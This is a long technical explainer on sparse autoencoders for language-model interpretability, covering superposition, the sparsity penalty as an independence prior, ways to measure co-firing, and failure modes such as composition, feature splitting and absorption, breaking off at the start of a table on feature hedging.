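# Are Sparse Autoencoder Features Independent? What Sparsity Training Does and Does Not Guarantee

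## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would it mean for its features to be independent?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one thing the larger network represents, such as "the text is French", so a person can see what the network has detected in its input or try to change it. Most uses of the dictionary depend on some kind of independence between its directions. Someone who inspects directions one at a time, adds up their effects, or strengthens one to steer the model's output is assuming that the others can be ignored. But "independent" has at least three meanings, and a dictionary can satisfy one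 and fail another.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model still used in experiments, each vector has 1,280 entries. Single entries, or neurons, tend to be hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

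Later work on sparse autoencoders builds on the account of features in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In this account, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. An activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), the sum at the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis.

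A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that kept all its features orthogonal could store only m of them. If the features can overlap slightly, the network can store far more, since the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, in which the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

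*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a smaller case that makes it easier to see why sparsity helps. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and a network has a single number to store them in. It can store the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that treats positive h as feature 1 and negative h as feature 2 is right whenever at most one feature is present. It fails when both are present, because h is then 0. If the features are independent, this happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores one feature and ignores the other has an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.05, storing the difference gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for storing one feature.

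The p² holds only because the two features occur independently. If they instead occur together with probability q, the error of sharing becomes 2q. Sharing then beats dropping a feature only when q is below p/2, meaning that when one feature is present, the other is present less than half the time. So dependence between features affects how a network should store them, even before anyone trains an autoencoder.

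### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Undoing superposition requires finding the list of directions and identifying the few present in each activation. Shi and colleagues point out that principal component analysis and the usual form of independent component analysis return at most m directions, which is too few when features outnumber dimensions. Independent component analysis looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible, but a sparse autoencoder has no such objective, although people sometimes talk as if it did. With a larger dictionary, infinitely many combinations of entries add up to the same activation, so the method narrows the choice by preferring combinations that use few entries. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) motivate this preference by observing that a whole dataset may span a huge number of concepts while a single sentence contains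 only a few.

Classical sparse coding runs a fresh search for the best combination on every activation. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single pass through an encoder, which is much cheaper and may return a somewhat worse combination. For an activation x with m entries, the encoder computes

z = σ(Ux + b)

where z has n entries, n is much larger than m, and σ is a function that sets most of them to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation:

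x̂ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here dᵢ, the i-th column of D, is the decoder direction of latent i. When the latent is active, it adds dᵢ, scaled by zᵢ, to the reconstruction. These directions usually have length one, because otherwise training could lower a penalty on z by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match.

Training adjusts U, b, D and c to minimise a loss, which in the general form given by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, is

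loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + αA

The first term is the reconstruction error, S penalises codes that are not sparse, and A is an optional term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

Four ways of imposing sparsity are common. An L1 penalty sets S to the sum of the latents' absolute values, which drives many latents to zero and shrinks the rest. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2024), keeps the B × k largest values across a batch of B inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), sets a latent to zero when it falls below that latent's learned threshold, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

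None of the four contains a term for how often two latents fire together or for the angle between two decoder directions. A sparsity penalty carries an implicit assumption about the data, but any independence that results from training is a by-product.

Two numbers are used to summarise a trained autoencoder's performance. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, or 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x). If the mean squared error is a fifth of the variance, the explained variance is 0.8. Researchers usually plot L0 and explained variance against each other. Neither measures whether the latents correspond to anything in particular.

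### Features and latents

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a property that the network represents and for a unit that the autoencoder has learned. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "feature" only for the property and call the learned unit a "latent". Peng and colleagues call the learned unit a "feature" and the property a "concept". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's usage is safer because it leaves open whether latents match features. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. They also cite the warning that came with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

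Features and latents can differ in whether they are independent, because the independence of features depends on the text and the network, while that of latents depends on the trained dictionary. Two features might be unrelated while the latents meant to track them overlap. A latent that represents a blend of two correlated features might also be less correlated with its neighbours than the features were with each other.

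"Real neural network features are rarely independent," Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write in describing their synthetic benchmark, and there is little doubt about this. Some features are dependent by definition. Every golden retriever is a dog and every dog is an animal, so a feature for "golden retriever" should never be present without the features for "dog" and "animal." The benchmark includes hierarchies like this one and makes sibling features, such as "dog" and "bird," mutually exclusive.

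### Three meanings of "independent"

Latents are statistically independent if the joint probability of their activation values equals the product of their separate probabilities, P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁) × … × P(zₙ). Learning that one latent is active then doesn't change the probabilities for the others. Independence depends on both the dictionary and the text that runs through the model, so the same autoencoder could come closer to independence on news articles than on computer code.

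Orthogonality concerns only the decoder, so one can check it without running any text through the model. Two directions are orthogonal if their cosine similarity is zero, and for directions of length one the cosine similarity is the dot product. A dictionary with more entries than dimensions cannot have all its directions orthogonal to each other, so the realistic claim is that all the cosine similarities are close to zero. Costa, Fel and colleagues report in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that the common one-layer designs "implicitly rely on a quasi-orthogonality assumption". Korznikov and colleagues, in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on high cosine similarity to the training loss.

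Isolated intervention is a causal claim. If we change one latent and pass the altered activation to the rest of the model, only that latent's concept should change in the output. Whether this happens depends on how the later layers use the activation, so we cannot determine it from the dictionary or the firing statistics.

Authors easily switch between these meanings. Clarke, in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, writes that "Ideal features would be linear and independent", then tests this ideal by counting which latents fire together. A 2024 talk, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, gives the practical reason that latents are easiest to interpret if they are independent. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains decoder directions to be harder to rebuild from one another and describes the result as greater "mutual independence", but measures success by co-firing, and so uses the same word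 for a geometric property and a statistical one. For Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, independence means that one can manipulate each concept selectively. They complain that the field judges concept representations one by one, "under implicit independence assumptions that may not hold in practice".

There is even some disagreement about whether independent firing belongs to the linear representation hypothesis at all. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that it does, implicitly: if one can manipulate each direction independently, the data must factor into independently varying quantities. I̶n̶ ̶c̶o̶n̶t̶r̶a̶s̶t̶

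*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version that requires only more directions than dimensions, pairwise cosines below some small ε, and few nonzero coefficients. It sets no condition on how often two coefficients are nonzero together. The narrower reading seems right, since two light switches can each work on their own even if a household always flips them together.

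Lubana et al. and Mencattini et al. mostly use "independence prior" in another sense, to mean that the latents at one token or image patch are independent of the latents at the next. This assumption concerns latents at different positions, so two latents could fire together on every token without violating it.

### Measuring dependence

The usual measure of co-firing is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two on/off variables. If latents 1 and 2 fire on fractions p₁ and p₂ of tokens, and fire together on a fraction p₁₂, then

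φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one latent is active on 100 of 1,000 tokens and another on 50. By chance, they would share 5 tokens on average, and φ is 0 if they share exactly 5. If the rarer latent fires only on tokens where the more common one does, they share 50 tokens and φ is 0.69. φ cannot reach 1 here because the two latents would have to fire on exactly the same tokens.

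Phi can be close to zero even when two rare latents never fire together. If each fires on a fraction p of tokens, their φ is −p/(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small. Levinson's autoencoder for GPT-2 large has 20,480 latents with 64 active on average, so a typical latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens, and two such latents that never fired together would have a φ of about −0.003. The mean absolute φ over all pairs was about 0.0023, which is weak evidence of independence because a great many of the pairs could still be mutually exclusive. Phi also ignores how strongly a latent fires, so two latents can have φ = 0 even if their strengths rise and fall together whenever both are active.

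Latents can have φ = 0 for every pair and still not be fully independent. Suppose latents A, B and C each fire on 10% of tokens and each pair coincides on 1%, exactly as chance predicts. Under full independence, all three would coincide on 0.1%. But the same pairwise figures also allow all three to coincide on 1%, so that whenever two of them fire, the third does too. Total correlation detects this dependence. It is the sum of the latents' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, where entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a variable's value, and it is zero only under full independence. In this example, the separate entropies add up to 1.407 bits and the joint entropy is 1.346, so the total correlation is about 0.06 bits. Computing it requires the probabilities of all on/off patterns, however, and a dictionary of 20,480 latents has 2²⁰⁴⁸⁰ of those. The same dictionary has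 about 209 million pairs, few enough for a computer to count how often each one coincides.

Conditional independence differs from both. Two latents are conditionally independent given a third variable if they are independent once its value is known. Suppose 10% of tokens come from French text, and one latent fires on accented letters and another on articles, but only in French text. Within that text, each fires half the time, independently of the other. Each then fires on 5% of all tokens, and they fire together on 2.5%, ten times the chance rate, which gives a φ of 0.47. Within French text φ is 0, so the correlation comes entirely from both latents being restricted to French. Conditioning can also create dependence. In the example of A, B and C, latents A and B are independent over all tokens, but among the tokens where C fires, A fires exactly when B does.

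The corresponding summary for geometry is nearest-neighbour cosine similarity, which is the largest absolute cosine between each decoder direction and any other, averaged over the dictionary. An average over all pairs would hide close neighbours, since a direction may have one close neighbour and thousands of distant ones. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is its coherence. By the Welch bound, the coherence of n directions in m dimensions is at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))). The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, for which the bound is about 0.035. These directions were initialised at random and then pushed apart by 100 steps of optimisation. Their nearest-neighbour cosine is about 0.15, or an angle of about 81 degrees, which is an example of what "nearly orthogonal" means in practice.

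### How the three claims come apart

Suppose two latents have decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and both fire on the same 100 tokens out of 1,000 and on no others. Their cosine similarity is 0 and their φ is 1. Their total correlation is 0.47 bits, equal to the entropy of either latent, because whether one fires determines whether the other does. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build a milder version with five exactly orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present 40% of the time, and one is positively correlated with the other four.

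Observing such a pair is not enough to tell which latent is responsible for anything the model does. Subtracting d₂'s contribution might help, since it leaves the coordinate along d₁ unchanged. But this intervention also produces an activation with one latent on and the other off, a combination the network may never have encountered in training, so the network's response may not reveal much about its ordinary behaviour.

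In the next example, d₁ is still (1, 0), but d₂ is (0.6, 0.8), and each latent fires on 10% of tokens, independently of the other in both timing and strength. They fire together on 1% of tokens. Phi and total correlation are both 0, but the cosine similarity of the directions is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. When latent 2 fires alone with strength 5, the activation is (3, 4), and its projection onto d₁ is 3, although latent 1 is inactive. An encoder that used d₁ itself as its detector would need a threshold to avoid treating this as latent 1 firing. A better detector for latent 1 is (1, −0.75), which gives 1 on d₁ and exactly 0 on d₂. In two dimensions, this correction exists for any two directions that are not parallel, so the overlap doesn't harm the readout. With thousands of directions in a few hundred dimensions, no set of linear detectors can cancel every overlap at once, so the encoder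 must also rely on sparsity to limit the remaining interference.

In the second example, the effect of an intervention depends on the later layers. Increasing latent 2 by 5 moves the activation 3 units along d₁. If a later layer detects the first concept by taking the activation's dot product with (1, −0.75), the result doesn't change. If it uses (1, 0) instead, the result rises by 3, so the intervention on latent 2 also affects the first concept. Interventions can have overlapping effects even when the directions are orthogonal, because a later neuron that responds to the sum of the two coordinates will react to either latent, and so will any output that depends on that neuron. Mueller and colleagues found a similar pattern in real language models, where latents that acted on separate subspaces still shifted several concepts at once.

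## What does the sparsity penalty assume, and what does it reward?

The loss contains no term for co-firing, and in examples small enough to work out by hand, the sparsity penalty can make latents more or less dependent than the features they are supposed to track. In both cases, the latents stop matching the features. There are two serious reasons to expect sparsity to produce independent latents, but both are weaker than they look. The first is that the L1 penalty can be derived from a probabilistic model in which the latents are independent. The second is an information-theoretic argument, which motivated early work on sparse coding in the 1990s, that a sparser code should have less dependent parts.

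### The L1 penalty as a prior

Suppose the latents follow independent Laplace distributions, with densities proportional to exp(−|zᵢ|/b). This density has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Suppose also that the activation is x = Dz plus Gaussian noise with variance s² in each coordinate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code z given the activation is

P(z | x) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2s²) × exp(−|z₁|/b) × … × exp(−|zₙ|/b)

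The most probable code is the one that minimises the negative logarithm of this expression. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by 2s² gives

‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|), where λ = 2s²/b

which is the L1 loss. An autoencoder's latents cannot be negative, so the Laplace distribution becomes a one-sided exponential, but the rest of the derivation is the same. Independence comes in where the logarithm turns the product of priors into a sum. A prior that made latents 1 and 2 likely to fire together would have added a term containing both z₁ and z₂.

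The penalty came before this interpretation. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why neurons in the visual cortex respond to short oriented edges. They minimised reconstruction error plus a cost on each coefficient, and got similar results with |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²) as the cost. They noted in a figure caption that the cost can be read as the negative logarithm of a prior with independent coefficients. Olshausen (1996) then worked out the probabilistic version in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*. In *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski put a Laplace prior on the coefficients of dictionaries with more entries than dimensions.

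Penalising the number of active latents, as JumpReLU does, can also be interpreted as assuming an independent prior. If each latent is on with probability π, independently of the others, each active latent adds log((1 − π)/π) to the negative log probability, so the penalty is proportional to the number of active latents. TopK doesn't fit this interpretation because requiring exactly k active latents makes them dependent. If you know that k of them are on, you know that all the others are off.

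The L1 penalty assumes both sparsity and independence, but these are separate assumptions. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe sparsity as the belief that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. The few factors that do matter can still depend on each other to any degree.

### Why the fitted codes need not follow the prior

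The prior and the data both affect which code the fitting procedure chooses, and the data can have any degree of dependence. For example, suppose two features have orthogonal directions of length one and always occur together, each with strength 1. If each feature has its own latent, the loss for each latent is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, both latents equal 0.9 whenever the features are present. Their φ is 1, even though the loss came from a prior under which they were independent.

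If the prior were exactly right, codes sampled from P(z | x) across the whole dataset would follow the prior, and their latents would be independent. But an autoencoder is trained to find the single most probable code for each input, and in those codes even individual latents don't follow the prior. A value drawn from a Laplace distribution has zero probability of being exactly zero, so a code sampled from the prior would have every latent active, while the most probable codes consist mostly of exact zeros.

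Olshausen and Field (1997) observed in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that when directions overlap, a sparse code uses only the ones it needs for a given input, so each coefficient is no longer a linear function of the input. Whether one latent should be active depends on how well the others already account for the activation.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) considers two on/off latents that fire independently, with Gaussian noise added to the activation. It proves that if their directions, d₁ and d₂, are neither orthogonal nor parallel, no encoder of the form f(w·x + b) gives the correct probability that latent 1 is on for every x. When latent 2 is clearly on or clearly off, the best direction for reading latent 1 is d₁. When it is uncertain whether latent 2 is on, the best direction tilts away from d₂ (if d₁ and d₂ have a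 positive cosine), because latent 2 might explain part of the evidence. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder reads each latent along one fixed direction, so some of its errors about latent 1 will depend on latent 2, which can make the codes dependent even when the features are independent.

The penalty also adds up over tokens, which leads to the assumption about different positions that Lubana and colleagues criticise. They found that the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. Mencattini and colleagues show that shuffling an image's patch activations and their codes in the same way leaves the loss unchanged. When they replaced the penalty with one that favours agreement between neighbouring patches, recovery of known concepts improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. So a poorly chosen prior can worsen concept recovery, even though the fitted codes can depart from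 it.

### What happened with natural images

Vision researchers encountered this problem long before anyone trained autoencoders on language models. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, passed photographs and sounds through pairs of linear filters. In their main example, the average response of one filter was zero whatever the other filter's response, so the two were uncorrelated. But they were not independent, because the spread of the first filter's responses grew with the magnitude of the second's. Both filters responded strongly near prominent parts of an image, such as the eyes in a face, and weakly elsewhere.

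The pattern was absent for white noise but persisted for orthogonal filters and for filters from a set optimised for independence. Schwartz and Simoncelli's explanation is that objects in a scene hide one another, whereas a linear code treats an image as a sum of parts. Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization*, add that no further linear processing can remove these dependencies. Dividing each filter's squared response by a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared responses reduced them considerably.

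Garrigues and Olshausen (2007), in *Learning Horizontal Connections in a Sparse Coding Model of Natural Images*, learned a sparse code with 256 directions from 16 × 16 image patches under the usual independent prior. They then fitted an Ising model to the on/off patterns of the coefficients. An Ising model has a weight for every pair of coefficients, positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. The largest positive weights connected directions with similar orientations.

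Garrigues and Olshausen compared the real frequencies of all 1,024 on/off patterns in a group of ten coefficients with the predictions of two models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the real ones, was 0.1 for a model with independent coefficients and 0.02 for the Ising model. The divergence from an independent model with the same firing rates is the total correlation, so pairwise weights accounted for about four fifths of the dependence in this group. They picked these ten coefficients for their strong connections, so a typical ten would presumably show less dependence.

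They then used the Ising model as the prior. At a similar reconstruction quality, the new codes had about half as many active coefficients. So at least for image patches, assuming independence made the codes less sparse than they could have been. But the new prior was no better for removing noise or filling in missing pixels.

### The best argument that sparsity produces independence

The definition of total correlation can be rearranged as

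H(z₁) + … + H(zₙ) = H(z) + total correlation

where H(zᵢ) is the entropy of one latent and H(z) is the joint entropy of the whole code. If the joint entropy is constant, anything that lowers the sum on the left lowers the total correlation by the same amount. Olshausen and Field make this argument in their 1996 paper, following the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed looking for a "minimum-entropy code". Sparsity seems a good way of getting one, because a latent that is nearly always zero has low entropy. An on/off latent that fires 20% of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and one that fires 5% of the time has 0.29.

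Their results were consistent with the argument. Training lowered the entropy of the coefficients from 4.6 bits to 4.0, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. If the joint entropy had stayed the same, a drop of 0.6 bits in each of their 192 coefficients would have removed about 115 bits of total correlation. But they did not measure the joint entropy, and the assumption that it stays fixed is the argument's weak point for autoencoders. The reconstruction term encourages the code to keep information about the activation, but training trades some reconstruction accuracy for sparsity. Deleting a latent that is independent of all the others, for example, lowers the sum of the individual entropies and the joint entropy equally, so the total correlation does not change.

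A bigger problem is that L0 and L1 don't measure entropy. L0 adds the same penalty each time a latent fires, however rare it is. But a firing carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability that the latent fires, so rarer latents carry more information per firing. One code can therefore have a lower L0 but a higher sum of entropies than another code for the same data, as happens with composition.

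### What the penalty leaves out

Expected L0 is the sum of each latent's probability of being active, and expected L1 is the sum of each latent's average absolute value. Both depend only on each latent's own distribution. If you take a table of codes with a row for every token and a column for every latent, and shuffle each column separately, you destroy the dependence between latents. But each latent still fires as often and as strongly as before, so average L0 and L1 don't change. The penalty can therefore affect co-firing only indirectly, by changing which directions the dictionary contains and how often each one fires.

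The reconstruction error does depend on pairs of latents, because expanding ‖x − Dz‖² gives a term 2zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) for every pair. If the two directions are orthogonal, this term is zero, and no other term in the loss contains both latents.

TopK is a partial exception because it rules out exact independence. If exactly K latents fire on every input, the number of active latents has zero variance. That variance equals the sum of the latents' individual variances and all the covariances between them. The individual variances are positive, so the covariances must have a negative sum.

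Fixing the number of active latents has very little effect on the correlations between them in a large dictionary. With 20,480 latents, 64 active at a time and equal firing rates, the average φ would be about −0.00005. The mean absolute φ that Levinson measured in a dictionary of this size was nearly 50 times as large. If the latents were independent, the number active would vary with a standard deviation of about 8. Fixing it at 64 adds about 4.3 bits of total correlation to a code whose entropy is over 600 bits. This argument doesn't apply to individual inputs under BatchTopK, which fixes only the total number of active latents across a batch.

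### Composition

Let A and B be independent features with orthogonal directions, each present with probability 0.2 and strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each feature has an L0 of 0.40 and a total correlation of 0. A dictionary with three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", has an L0 of 0.36, because the first two each fire 16% of the time and the third fires 4% of the time. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly. The three-latent dictionary also has a lower L1 penalty, about 0.377 instead of 0.40. The combined direction has length √2 before it is rescaled to unit length, so the "both" latent fires with value √2, which adds less to the penalty than two latents with value 1.

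At most one of the three latents can be active at a time, so they are not independent. Their total correlation is about 0.07 bits, and the φ between "A only" and "B only" is −0.19. Both dictionaries have a joint entropy of 1.44 bits, since each code shows exactly which features are present. Replacing A and B with the three latents therefore raises the sum of the separate entropies, even though it lowers L0. A firing of "both" carries log₂(1/0.04) = 4.64 bits, the same as separate firings of A and B combined, but adds one to L0 instead of two. The sparsity penalty favours the three-latent dictionary, whereas Barlow's criterion would favour the one with A and B.

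Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Tree SAE* that using one latent for "red triangle", for example, instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle" can lower L0 at the same reconstruction loss. This saving occurs only under certain conditions.

One condition for composition to lower the loss is that the strengths of A and B keep roughly the same ratio. If they vary independently, each with variance v, a single combined direction can't capture the difference between them, which adds an average squared error of v. Using one direction also saves one active latent, which reduces an L0 penalty by λ. Composition then lowers the total loss only if v is less than λ.

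Another condition is that not too many features are active at once. Take two sets of nine features, such as nine colours and nine shapes in a busy picture, with three active from each set. A dictionary with a latent for each feature has 18 latents and an L0 of 6, while a dictionary with a latent for each colour–shape pair has 81 latents and an L0 of 9. In general, if *a* features are active in one set and *b* in the other, L0 is *a* + *b* with separate latents and *a* × *b* with paired ones, so pairing lowers L0 only when one of the sets has a single active feature. This example can be used against the claim that autoencoders always learn combinations, but it doesn't cover every kind of combination. If exactly three of the nine features in each set are always active, each set has 84 possible triples, and a dictionary with a latent for each triple would have 168 latents and an L0 of 2.

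Latents for combinations can also displace latents for rarer features. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, a 2024 post by Till, describes a dictionary with room for three latents and data with three features, two common and one rare. Continuing the example, suppose a rare feature C is present with probability c. Under an L0 penalty, using the third latent for C gives a loss of λ(0.40 + c), while using it for "both" gives 0.36λ + c. With λ = 0.2, ignoring C gives the lower loss if C is present on fewer than 1% of inputs. A wider dictionary has room for C, but also for more combinations, including the same pair in different proportions.

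Independent features can even end up sharing one latent if their directions overlap enough. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider "child" features such as apple, banana and pear, which occur independently and have directions v + αrᵢ. Here v is a shared "parent" direction for fruit, and the rᵢ are orthogonal to v and to each other. When k children are present, giving each its own latent costs λk and reconstructs the activation perfectly. Using only v costs λ, plus a squared error of α²k from the missing parts. The shared latent is cheaper when

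λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 when two children are present and 0.67 when four are. When only one child is present, sharing never lowers the penalty. Zhang and colleagues found the formula accurate to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings they checked, but this check compares the two penalties directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Training TopK autoencoders on such data was a more informative test. They switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings and learned a mixture of parent and child directions in the other four.

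### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. Till's post discusses an example from Anthropic's early work on autoencoders. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose. A dictionary with 16,384 had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the model might contain many fine-grained features, which wider dictionaries gradually uncover. Till thinks it more likely that the model has separate features for "the" and for each subject, and that wider dictionaries have room for more combinations of them.

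The clusters of similar directions that Anthropic found don't settle this, because both explanations predict them. If "the", "mathematics" and "physics" have orthogonal directions, then the combinations "the in mathematics" and "the in physics" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share "the". A lower L0 also wouldn't show that the model itself uses the combinations. Its later layers use whichever features are useful for their computations, and these don't have to give the sparsest description of one layer.

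A commenter on the post considers the limit of splitting, where a dictionary with unlimited latents could have one for every distinct activation. Reconstruction would be perfect with an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing about the structure of the data. Till doubts that a one-layer encoder could do this, because latents for nearby activations would also fire. The latents in such a code would look almost independent by the usual measures. With a million equally likely activations, the φ between any two latents would be about −0.000001, and the total correlation would be 1.44 bits, compared with a joint entropy of 20 bits. Low dependence is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

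### Absorption

Suppose a parent feature is present on 25% of inputs, and a child feature is present on 5%, always together with the parent. If one latent matched each feature, L0 would be 0.30. But if the decoder direction of the child's latent becomes the sum of the two feature directions, that latent can reconstruct both features on the 5% of inputs where they occur together. The parent's latent then has to fire only on the remaining 20%. This change, called absorption, lowers L0 to 0.25 and L1 from 0.30 to 0.27 without making reconstruction worse.

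The φ between the two latents falls from 0.40 to −0.11. The latents now never fire together, even though one of the features is present whenever the other is. The table compares this with composition.

| Code | L0 | Sum of separate entropies (bits) | Joint entropy (bits) | Total correlation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 0.40 | 1.444 | 1.444 | 0 |
| A only; B only; both | 0.36 | 1.511 | 1.444 | 0.067 |
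| Parent; child | 0.30 | 1.098 | 0.992 | 0.106 |
| Parent without child; child | 0.25 | 1.008 | 0.992 | 0.017 |

Unlike composition, which turns independent features into dependent latents, absorption turns dependent features into latents that are much closer to independent. Here the entropy argument works as Olshausen and Field intended, because joint entropy stays the same while L0 and total correlation both fall. But the parent latent no longer fires when the child feature is present, and the directions are less orthogonal than before. If the parent and child features are at right angles, the absorbing latent's direction is at 45 degrees to the parent's.

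In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced this effect and named it absorption. They trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, one present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. When all four features were independent, each latent matched one feature. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, its latent learned the sum of both directions, and the latent for the common feature stopped firing on those inputs. The two features that were still independent each kept a matching latent. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

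Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in the small language model Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope autoencoders. The model had to identify the first letter of a word, a task where the correct answer is always known. One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not fire on the word "short". Another latent, which fired on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations), about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer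 had a significant effect.

To measure how common absorption was, they counted words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They included a word only if one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including TopK ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count misses some absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. The method doesn't work beyond layer 17, because by then the model has already moved the information about the letter to another token.

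Ordinary splitting was easier to deal with than absorption. Some dictionaries had one latent for words beginning with a capital "L" and another for words beginning with a small "l", and using both together recovered the general feature. Absorption leaves gaps that are harder to notice, because someone who looks only at the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly won't see the inputs on which it should have fired but didn't.

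Later work has refined the measurement of absorption and found ways to reduce it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts on GPT-2. It also includes partial absorption, by measuring how much of the feature's direction comes from latents other than the main ones. Cao and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and between 32 and 80 active. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, the smallest of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so its general latents cannot leave gaps for more specific ones to fill. They had less absorption, splitting and composition than TopK. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one after another to explain what remains of the activation, had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than TopK,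 so good reconstruction evidently does not show that a dictionary is free of absorption.

Cao and colleagues' own design arranges the latents in a tree and lets a child fire only when its parent does. This deliberately makes the two latents dependent, which removes the gap in the parent latent. The design scored about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and reconstructed the activations better, but more of its latents never fired.

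However, co-firing alone does not identify a real parent and child. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when a latent for times of day and weekdays was also active, but the time latent was only weakly active on those words and had nothing to do with their meaning. They also found a latent that fired on 20% of tokens with no clear meaning, and so appeared to be the parent of many others. They therefore add a geometric test to the statistical one, requiring the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept.

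## What happens when the underlying features are correlated?

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but weaker correlations can also distort a dictionary. When an autoencoder has too few latents, or too few active at once, a latent can lower the reconstruction error by mixing in parts of features correlated with the one it represents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this problem. The clearest evidence comes from toy models, where the experimenter chooses the true features and can compare them with what the autoencoder learns.

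### One latent for two features

The smallest experiment in *Feature Hedging* has two features with orthogonal directions, f₁ and f₂, and an autoencoder with a single latent. Each feature has strength 1 when present. Feature f₁ is present on 25% of inputs, and the four versions of the experiment differ in how often f₂ appears with it.

| Relation between the features | P(f₂ when f₁ is present) | P(f₂ when f₁ is absent) | φ | What the latent learned |
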